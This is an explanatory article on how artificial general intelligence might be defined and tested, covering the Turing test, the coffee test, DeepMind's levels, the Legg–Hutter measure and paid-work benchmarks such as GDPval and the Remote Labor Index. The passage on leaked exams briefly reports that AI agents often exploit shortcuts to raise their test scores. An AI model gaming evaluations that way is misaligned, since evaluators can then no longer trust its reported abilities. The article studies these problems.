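# What counts as artificial general intelligence: tests of reliable work, efficient learning and self-improvement

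## The term and the idea of testing for it by behaviour

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, unlike a program that does one thing, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several large companies aim to build one, but researchers have never agreed on what would count as AGI. In his online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), Wang calls any claim that AGI has arrived a personal opinion, because the field has no common measure to check it against.

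Many proposed measures of AGI are based only on what a system does: whether it performs assigned work reliably, learns new skills from little experience, keeps what it has learned, and improves itself or builds better successors. The idea of judging a machine this way is almost fifty years older than the term AGI.

### Where the term came from, and how its meaning moved

The earliest known use of the term is in a conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that automated weapons production could set off an unstoppable arms race. Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence, from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems had to be able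 to replace human brains in this work, but they did not have to copy the brain or be "conscious". That was enough for his argument, because an automated arms factory is equally dangerous whether or not the machine running it is conscious.

Hardly anyone adopted the phrase, and it was later coined again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the obvious alternative, "strong AI", had two drawbacks. Its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the people who had built very good chess programs, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis,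 associated with John Searle, that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel was not entirely happy with the new name either, because every real system is better at some problems than at others, so none will ever be "totally general".

He and his colleagues wanted a contrast with narrow AI, meaning programs for single tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the term in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal after successes like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a slight on everyone else, and points out that some of the supposedly narrow work, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.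 Goertzel recalled in Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that a first workshop in 2006 made him realise how many researchers had been hiding AGI projects for fear of their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008.

This community called a machine "general" if it could learn to solve problems in any domain, even if it could not solve them yet. Wang cites a statement he and Goertzel published in 2007 that an AGI has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". According to Wang, most people now find it natural to read the term as meaning a system that can solve all the problems humans can solve. A system could make a lot of progress towards meeting one of these definitions and little towards the other.

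The meaning of AGI shifted further as companies used the term. On Mitchell's account, common definitions dropped physical work because robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its charter in terms of economically valuable work. The term also became mixed up with the idea of superhuman ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or consciousness. How many kinds of task a system can do is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were already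 general, though they were barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived some years ago, when machines acquired language and the list of things one could ask of them became open-ended.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, denies that the same kind of system is general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would have read far less than people have and learned much better from it. The two men could agree on every fact about the models, because Agüera y Arcas judges a system by the range of what it can do and Bach by how efficiently it learned to do it. OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI had come or was close could therefore look late by Agüera y Arcas's standard and premature by Bach's.

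A more radical objection is that the term refers to nothing. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural", and that AGI is mostly a good marketing slogan. She argues that abilities trade off. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but the same restlessness makes them poor long-term planners. Goertzel had already conceded that nothing is totally general. But some systems can still be more general than others, and a test only has to make that comparison.

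### Checking behaviour instead of asking about minds

An operational criterion is a condition stated so that competent observers can check from behaviour whether a system meets it. A driving examiner, for example, watches a candidate turn, signal and park, without having to decide whether he truly understands traffic.

The classic example for machines is Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He argued that if the meaning of "think" lies in how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes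 the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes.

He also defended the swap against the objection that people still raise first. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that if feeling is the only proof of thought, then nobody has proof that other people think either, and that we rely instead on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners who suspect a student of parroting likewise judge him by how well his answers hold up under questioning. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious but held that his question could be answered without solving the mystery.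 This seems right, but a machine's score on such a test would not show whether it can suffer.

Turing's sample questions for the imitation game range from poetry to addition to a chess endgame, so a machine that survived a skilled interrogator would need wide knowledge and the ability to defend its answers. It would not need to do anything else, because the players may brag as much as they like and the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A machine could claim to have run a shipping company without having to show that it could run one. The game also favours mimicry. A machine that adds too fast and too accurately gives itself away, so its programmers would have to build in errors. Turing called it a very strong objection that a machine might think in a quite unhuman way and therefore fail, but he replied that we need not worry about this if a machine passes. Failing the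 test therefore shows little about whether a machine can think.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute typed conversations in which each judge faced one person and one machine. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, when a rate of 30 per cent would have met Turing's forecast. The result shows that a model can pass for a person in a short chat, but leaves open whether the same model could hold down a job.

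The coffee test errs in the opposite direction. It comes from a 2007 prediction by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak that nobody would build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel and others turned the prediction into a criterion. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists it among several candidates. The robot must enter an average American home, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee. A system couldn't pass by talking. The test would measure perception, search, handling of objects and some ability to cope with an unfamiliar room, but it would miss nearly everything that the imitation game covers. A robot that passed might be unable to explain what coffee is, while a system that could do a lawyer's desk work would fail because it has no arms.

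A pass would show generality only if the home is "unfamiliar". A robot with a rehearsed routine for one known kitchen would prove little, so Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* makes the condition stricter by specifying any randomly chosen home. Even then, a robot might pass without general intelligence. MIRI recalls that in 1958 leading researchers expected a successful chess machine to reach the core of human intellect, and that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a driverless car as a sign of AGI. But Google built its car partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand.

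According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap Meeting*, participants in a planning meeting that Goertzel helped to organise therefore looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do and no hand-coded narrow program could. This criterion is less useful now that engineers train systems instead of coding them by hand, because a robot trained on a million kitchens could be as narrow as a program from the 1990s. The roadmap that came out of these discussions, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), offered seven scenarios as milestones, so a trick that solved one would be less likely to undermine the whole test. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had gone further and proposed ordinary paid jobs as the test.

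### How a current model is made and used

The systems that people now argue about are mostly large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. During training, the model takes a passage of text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. Software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Over trillions of words the predictions become very good, which requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of helpful answers and on tasks where a computer can check success, such as writing a program that has to run.

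After that the weights usually stay fixed. Every customer uses the same weights, and conversations don't change them. The model can still adapt to its current input. If a user gives it four product names with the stock codes a firm has made up for them, then adds a fifth name, it will often infer the rule and produce the right code. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input.

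By itself, a model turns input into output and stops. To make it do a job with many steps, developers wrap it in ordinary software called a harness. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, carries out the action specified in the model's output (such as opening a file or running a command), returns the result as new input, and repeats this until the job is finished. A model that works towards a goal in such a loop is an agent. The harness can also store notes and feed them back later, so a system with frozen weights can have a memory of sorts. One speaker at the World Science Festival, a series of public science events, credits most of the progress over the last couple of years to harnesses rather than bigger models. Even if that overstates the contribution of harnesses, a test score depends on both the model and its harness.

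Scores usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some popular benchmarks are exams written for people, such as the bar exam. Mitchell warned in Scientific American against interpreting a machine's results on these exams as one would a person's. Such an exam may not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can apply what it knows, and a machine that scores as well as a lawyer may be unable to do the other things that a person with that score can do.

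### A new employee

In a new bookkeeper's first weeks, a firm wants to know whether she is reliable, meaning that she gets the accounts right every month, including the month when two invoices go missing. If her work were brilliant on average but badly wrong one month in ten, somebody would have to check all of it, and the firm would save little by employing her.

Then the firm changes how it records travel expenses. A colleague takes her through three claims and she does the fourth herself. Three examples are enough for her, and the firm could not have supplied ten thousand. Researchers use the term "sample efficiency" for how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

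After six months, the bookkeeper is better at the job. She knows which supplier tends to bill twice and which manager never answers email, and she can still do what she learned in the first week. This is called continual learning, and it needs its own test. A model with fixed weights might match her on the monthly accounts and, through in-context learning, on the new expense rule, yet start each day with no memory of earlier work except whatever notes the harness has kept.

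The bookkeeper gets better by using the brain she already has. Some definitions of AGI include a stronger kind of improvement, in which a system redesigns itself or builds a more capable system that goes on to build another. This idea has been close to the subject from the start. Turing expected that a machine might help to write its own programs and modify them after observing its results. Gubrud mentioned the possibility that human-level AI systems would take part in their own improvement as engineers, with an explosion of intelligence to follow. A system could improve the design without learning on the job, or the reverse. For example, an agent with frozen weights could help its developers design a much stronger successor, but it would later know about that work only from its notes.

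## What a test has to fix in advance, and what passing it can show

A firm that wants to test whether software could replace its bookkeeper has to make several choices first. It could compare the software with her, with the average bookkeeper, or with someone who has done the accounts for only a month. It could include or leave out the yearly trip to the warehouse to count the stock. She uses a spreadsheet, so the firm must decide whether the software gets one too, and how much to spend on computing. Anyone who tests for AGI faces these choices over a far longer list of tasks, and each choice can change the result.

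### Which people, with which tools

The comparator is the person or group against whom testers judge a system. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human level" is not a fixed comparator, because people differ too much in schooling, culture and access to tools.

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed two different standards. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system with adults who already have the skill in question, so only literate and fluent people count when the task is writing English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two standards are far apart for reading chest X-rays. Most adults who finished school can't read one, so a system slightly better than guesswork could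 beat the median of the representative sample and still do worse than every radiologist. The choice would hardly matter for following a recipe. A tester could also require a system to match the best expert in each field, but no human would pass that test, since nobody is both the best surgeon and the best tax lawyer.

When a test compares an AI system with people, the tools allowed can matter as much as the people chosen. Suppose a mathematician and an AI system each get one day to work on the same twenty problems. Some need only a good idea, while others also need a calculation with thousands of terms. With pencil and paper she solves nine, and the system, which can run code, solves thirteen. With a computer algebra package she solves sixteen, so the system now loses even though its own performance hasn't changed. If she may also consult the AI system, it will rarely beat her, because she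 can submit its answers whenever they are better than her own. And if the system costs 5,000 dollars a problem while she costs 600 dollars a day, a customer might hire her even if she has only pencil and paper.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison should have tools, and suspect that the answer depends on the task. Their example is the self-driving car. A regulator would learn little from comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes the simpler rule that people and machines should get identical instructions, answer formats and tools. This is fair to both, but an employer choosing between them would rather know how each performs with the tools it would have on the job.

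Cost gets less attention. Lassiter and Bent (2026) write in *Defining AI Agents* that agents differ widely in their running costs and harnesses, and that existing evaluations fail to account for this. A table of scores can therefore rank a cheap system with a simple harness below an expensive one with an elaborate harness, without showing that their budgets differed.

### Google DeepMind's levels

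Morris and colleagues based a grading scheme on their choice of comparator. They rate a system's performance at one of six levels and also class the system as narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
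| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

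The range of tasks has to include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own knowledge and learning, such as learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help, and working out what other people think. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential because developers can't prepare a system for every use. They also rate a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work, so a law that kept AI out of hospitals would not lower a system's level.

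"Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. Its overall rating for them was "Emerging AGI". Those models are long out of date, but the levels are still useful for comparing what people mean by AGI. Agüera y Arcas's view that language models were already general corresponds to the Emerging level, while OpenAI's charter definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, comes closer to Exceptional. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived could therefore have in mind systems three levels apart.

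A weakness of the scheme is that it has six grades for performance but treats generality as all or nothing. Suppose a test has a hundred tasks. One system is at the 99th percentile on 45 of them and no better than an unskilled person on the rest, while another is no better than an unskilled person on all hundred. Both are rated Emerging AGI, because a system has to reach a level on most tasks to earn it. It is also unclear how many tasks are enough. Morris and colleagues write "most" when they define the levels, but later expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent, and they call the exact figure an open research question. They recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels behind the overall rating. That would distinguish the two imaginary systems, but the overall rating would then add little. A ten-domain score proposed in 2025 grades breadth as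 well as depth.

They also didn't supply a benchmark, because they thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one group of authors. Google DeepMind still had no such benchmark in March 2026, when Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the newer framework in the post *Measuring progress toward AGI*. They noted the lack of tools for evaluating general intelligence and opened a public contest to build some.

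### Whether physical tasks count

Morris and colleagues argue that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. Gubrud's original definition, however, included running a mine, and one of five tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is to work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical skills can be separated at all. One reason to take this doubt seriously is that people learn much of what they know about objects by handling them, such as how far a full cup can tilt. Even Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge some cognitive tasks require.

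A defender of screen-only tests could reasonably reply that the tester needn't settle whether a system can acquire such knowledge without a body. If it can't, it will fail the tasks that require the knowledge, and if it passes, it must have got the knowledge some other way, perhaps from text or video. But this doesn't help the tester choose the tasks, and a purely cognitive test leaves out some thinking as well as physical work. An electrician who traces a fault by the warmth and smell of a junction box is reasoning as well as sensing. To put the problem on a screen, somebody has to write down that the box is warm and smells of burning, and noticing this was much of the diagnosis.

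### A measure with no people in it

If the trouble comes from comparing machines with people, one way out is to leave people out. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI and later co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, attempted this with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

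$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment, μ, might be a maze or a game of chess, with a rule for giving rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards over all environments in E, each multiplied by a weight that halves for every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a thirty-bit description about one in a billion.

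One sample environment is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger reward on the way down. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom and collects less reward overall.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. After 2, 4, 6, 8 a sensible person expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. In a simple environment the simple guess is usually correct, so an agent that makes such guesses gains most where the weights are largest. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess but scores very low overall, because chess is complex and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which action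 has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. That is a reasonable ranking of generality, even though the program would play chess badly.

Nobody can calculate Υ. To find K(μ), one must show that no program shorter than the best one found describes the environment, but no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output or run forever. Even if K were known, the sum covers infinitely many environments, so a practical test could only sample them.

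A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the role of the language is played by a reference machine, a universal computer that the tester chooses. Switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. This constant is harmless for many mathematical purposes, but here it appears in an exponent, so a twenty-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

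Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. To give the idle agent a high score, one picks a machine on which a particular environment has a very short program. This environment behaves like an ordinary mixture of all the others as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no reward ever again once the agent takes any other action. Conversely, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost nothing on another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the similar point that, with the right choice of machine, a single environment can determine an agent's whole score to within any margin.

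One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test by drawing random programs from one simple machine, and found that the results were sensible and held up under minor changes to it. They were encouraged that this was the first machine they had tried, but it was also the only one. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but point out that nobody has defined a natural one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that even with a sensible machine, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. So the measure doesn't require a comparison with humans, but the tester still decides which tasks matter by choosing a programming language.

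### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In January 2026, Majumdar made this dependence the main point, arguing that the claim "the system is an AGI" is incomplete until one specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of computing, memory, time, practice and outside tools. Majumdar then listed nine conditions for AGI, each relative to that specification. For breadth, for instance, the system must have at least a set probability, such as 95 per cent, of achieving at least a set score on a randomly drawn task.

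Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on the mix of tasks by taking one task that the system does well and another that it does badly, and setting the pass mark between the two scores. The system then passes a test made up only of the first task and fails one made up only of the second. The proof is valid but shows little, because nobody would call a test with one task a test of generality. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can overturn the verdict, but the proof does not establish this. Suppose the breadth condition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks, and a system never fails on the original mix. A tester could replace 4 per cent of the mix with tasks the system cannot do, and it would still pass. Majumdar's argument works only if the replaced share is larger than the tolerated failure rate.

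Another, more useful theorem is that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible mixes of those tasks equals its score on its worst task. So a system can be called general regardless of the mix only if it does well on its worst task, and no human would meet that standard.

Anyone who claims generality must still state the tasks and their weights. That requirement is sensible, but it hardly makes the idea of AGI meaningless. A driving test in Bergen samples only Bergen's roads, and the licence is worth having even though it is a poor guide to how well someone would drive in Cairo.

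### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the obvious way of finishing Majumdar's sentence, which is with the tasks that people do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they say this makes humanity the model of generality by definition. They argue that people are not general but specialised in what their ancestors needed to survive. Walking feels easier to us than chess because humans evolved to walk over a very long time, but chess is easier for a computer. Their best example is that humans are bad at chess. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

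They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do tasks that humans can't do at all. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A model that can do a thousand tasks but can't learn another would rate well under many definitions of AGI, but on this measure it would rate below a system that starts with ten skills and learns a new one every afternoon.

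Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already replied to the claim about humans, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence and that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time and memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because no test can offer unlimited time. But the limits on what people can handle are a problem only if AGI means solving every computable problem. Most definitions require only roughly human breadth, which is a coherent standard even if the word "general" overstates it.

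The replacement also has many of the same problems. Somebody has to decide which tasks are important, and "exceed humans" still requires choosing which humans to compare the system with, which raises the same questions about schooling and software. Goldfeder and colleagues fault OpenAI's definition because testers would have to measure performance on an ever-growing set of tasks, but measuring how fast a system adapts also requires a steady supply of new tasks. The proposal seems right to shift attention from the skills a system has to how fast it gains more. Morris and colleagues had partly done this by requiring metacognitive tasks, but they made learning one requirement among many.

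### The lookup table and the leaked exam

All of these tests measure only behaviour, and the philosopher Ned Block published the classic objection to that in 1981. If a typed conversation has a limited length, only finitely many conversations are possible, because the keyboard has a limited number of symbols. In principle, programmers could store a sensible reply for every point in every conversation in a giant table. A machine that only looked up its next line in that table would pass Turing's test, but it would seem to have no intelligence of its own.

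The objection also applies to the universal measure, despite its infinitely many environments. Using a version of the formula that discounts later rewards, Leike and Hutter showed that a finite table can get arbitrarily close to any agent's score. The table stores what that agent would do in the early steps, and discounting makes the rewards after that too small to matter.

If a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, Legg and Hutter don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. This position is consistent, and it may be enough for someone who wants a job done. They also report a different reply from David Dowe, which is to require that the machine hold its knowledge in compressed form. That would rule out the table, but the examiner would have to look inside the machine, so the test would no longer be purely about behaviour.

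Unseen tasks and limited resources together give a better answer. Block's table contains a reply to every possible question, so unseen questions alone don't defeat it. But the table would have to be complete, and a complete table cannot exist. A text of 1,000 characters drawn from thirty symbols can take about 10^1477 forms, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. So if a machine of ordinary size does well on questions its makers could not have foreseen, it must be doing something other than looking up whole answers. A limit on size is also easy to check from outside. Legg and Hutter would keep such limits out of the definition of intelligence, since nobody would call a rat with human abilities cleverer than a human because its brain is smaller, but a test can still include them.

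In practice, the problem is a much smaller table, since a published benchmark with 500 questions needs only 500 entries. Once the questions and answers are on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, and its weights may then store some of the answers even if nobody meant to cheat. Testers call this contamination. To check for it, they can change the names and numbers in a question without changing the method of solution. If a model gets the original right and the altered version wrong, it probably memorized the answer. Testers can also compare the model's scores on questions published before and after its training data was collected, provided the questions are equally hard.

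Keeping test questions completely secret would not remove every shortcut. Legg and Hutter cite a 2003 program that could earn a respectable IQ score with methods made for the usual types of question. It would do just as well on new questions of the same types, but they warn that such a machine could be almost useless at anything else. Agents have more ways to take shortcuts because they can act during a test. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often exploit shortcuts that raise their scores, and that existing evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. A shared testing system from 2025 includes an automated review of agents' logs intended to catch these shortcuts.

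Hidden tests, then, also have to be varied. The ARC tests, for example, use hidden puzzles that each follow a different rule. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new kinds of task. They also point out that testers can show that a system is not an AGI by finding things that people can typically do and it can't. No number of passes proves that a system is an AGI, but after enough varied attempts the remaining failures may be too odd to matter in practice.

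If testers draw tasks at random from a stated collection, they can estimate how often a system would fail across the whole collection. If the system succeeds on all of 300 fresh tasks, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on no more than about 1 per cent of the collection. The estimate holds only for that collection and under the conditions of the test.

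## Doing the work people are paid for

Paid work is a large collection of tasks that already exists outside the laboratory and has prices attached. In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed using it to replace Turing's imitation game. A machine would pass his employment test by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines performed acceptably. MIRI considers this more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot enrol at a university, take classes like any other student and get a degree. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a program that could only do computer work couldn't get full marks.

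The test is appealing because AI researchers don't choose the tasks. An employer who pays a financial examiner presumably needs the work done, while a puzzle may matter only to the people who wrote it.

### OpenAI's definition, word by word

The best-known economic definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's newer principles emphasize AGI less, but journalists still measure OpenAI's models against the charter.

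The word "autonomous" excludes tools such as spreadsheets, which add faster than any accountant but need somebody to decide what to add. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes the word to mean that a system can work "without a human directing every action". This doesn't settle how much supervision is too much, since employees are supervised too. A reasonable standard is that the system should need no more supervision than a competent person in the same job. Test scores are of little use in judging this. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which measures whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. A manager would also want to know whether she could spot the failures without redoing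 the work.

"Outperform" might refer to quality, speed or price. If a system writes a slightly worse market report than an analyst, but in four minutes and for a dollar, some customers will prefer it and others won't. Outperforming also means doing better than a person, while the two main benchmarks of paid work count a tie as a success.

"Most" is harder to interpret, because it could mean most tasks or most jobs. Imagine an economy with ten jobs, each made up of ten equally long tasks. A system that can do six tasks in every job does 60 per cent of the work, but it scores zero on Nilsson's measure because it can't do any job in full. A system that can do every task in six jobs and none in the other four also does 60 per cent of the work, and it scores 60 per cent on Nilsson's measure.

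"Economically valuable" normally means that somebody pays for the work, so an hour spent cleaning an office counts but an hour spent cleaning one's own kitchen does not. People also disagree about how to weight the paid work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against weighting by share of GDP or by occupation, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their benchmark, *GDPx*, published by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, tests chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other fields, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 per cent. Choosing fields this way may be good for predicting revenue, but a benchmark that omits so much of the economy cannot show whether a system does "most" valuable work.

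### Comparing the finished product: GDPval

OpenAI has also built a benchmark of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, these are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, and workers in all 44 together earn 3 trillion dollars a year. An occupation counted as mostly digital if a language model classified at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital.

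Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet while following international health standards. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. To grade a model, other experts in the occupation compare its work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and either pick the better one or call a tie. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

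The graders weren't always blind in practice, because work by xAI's Grok sometimes included the model's name and work by Anthropic's Claude was often in the first person. Human graders agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time, so any single verdict is weak evidence, though an average over many comparisons is steadier.

When the benchmark launched in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons with professionals. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. Two equally good experts with the same rate of ties would each win or tie 57 per cent, so the model outperformed the professionals on average on these tasks. The average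 does not show whether the model would do equally well if it repeated the same task, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on it.

Later results are harder to interpret. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The company has since made an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test, but that difference doesn't show how close either model is to a professional.

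GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each prompt contains the full context, the model gets no chance to ask questions, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need proprietary software, extensive unwritten know-how or communication with other people. When they gave models less context, performance fell. Brand and Burnham add that hindsight makes about 5 per cent of the tasks easier. One of these tasks is a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

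### Satisfying the client: the Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mostly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of work the freelancers had already sold. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 projects in total. Each project consists of a written brief, the files the freelancer had to work with, and the finished product. One brief asks for a musical arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" and another for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. The projects took people an average of 29 hours and cost an average of 633 dollars, with a median of 200 dollars.

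Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether it fulfils the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they agree 94.4 per cent of the time. High agreement is less impressive when nearly all the work fails, as it did at launch, because evaluators who rejected everything would always agree. The best system at the time, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The most common faults were amateurish quality and incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too soon.

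Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate by July 2026 was 15.8 per cent, from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, based on 218 of the projects.) All three models now have successors, so current systems would probably score higher.

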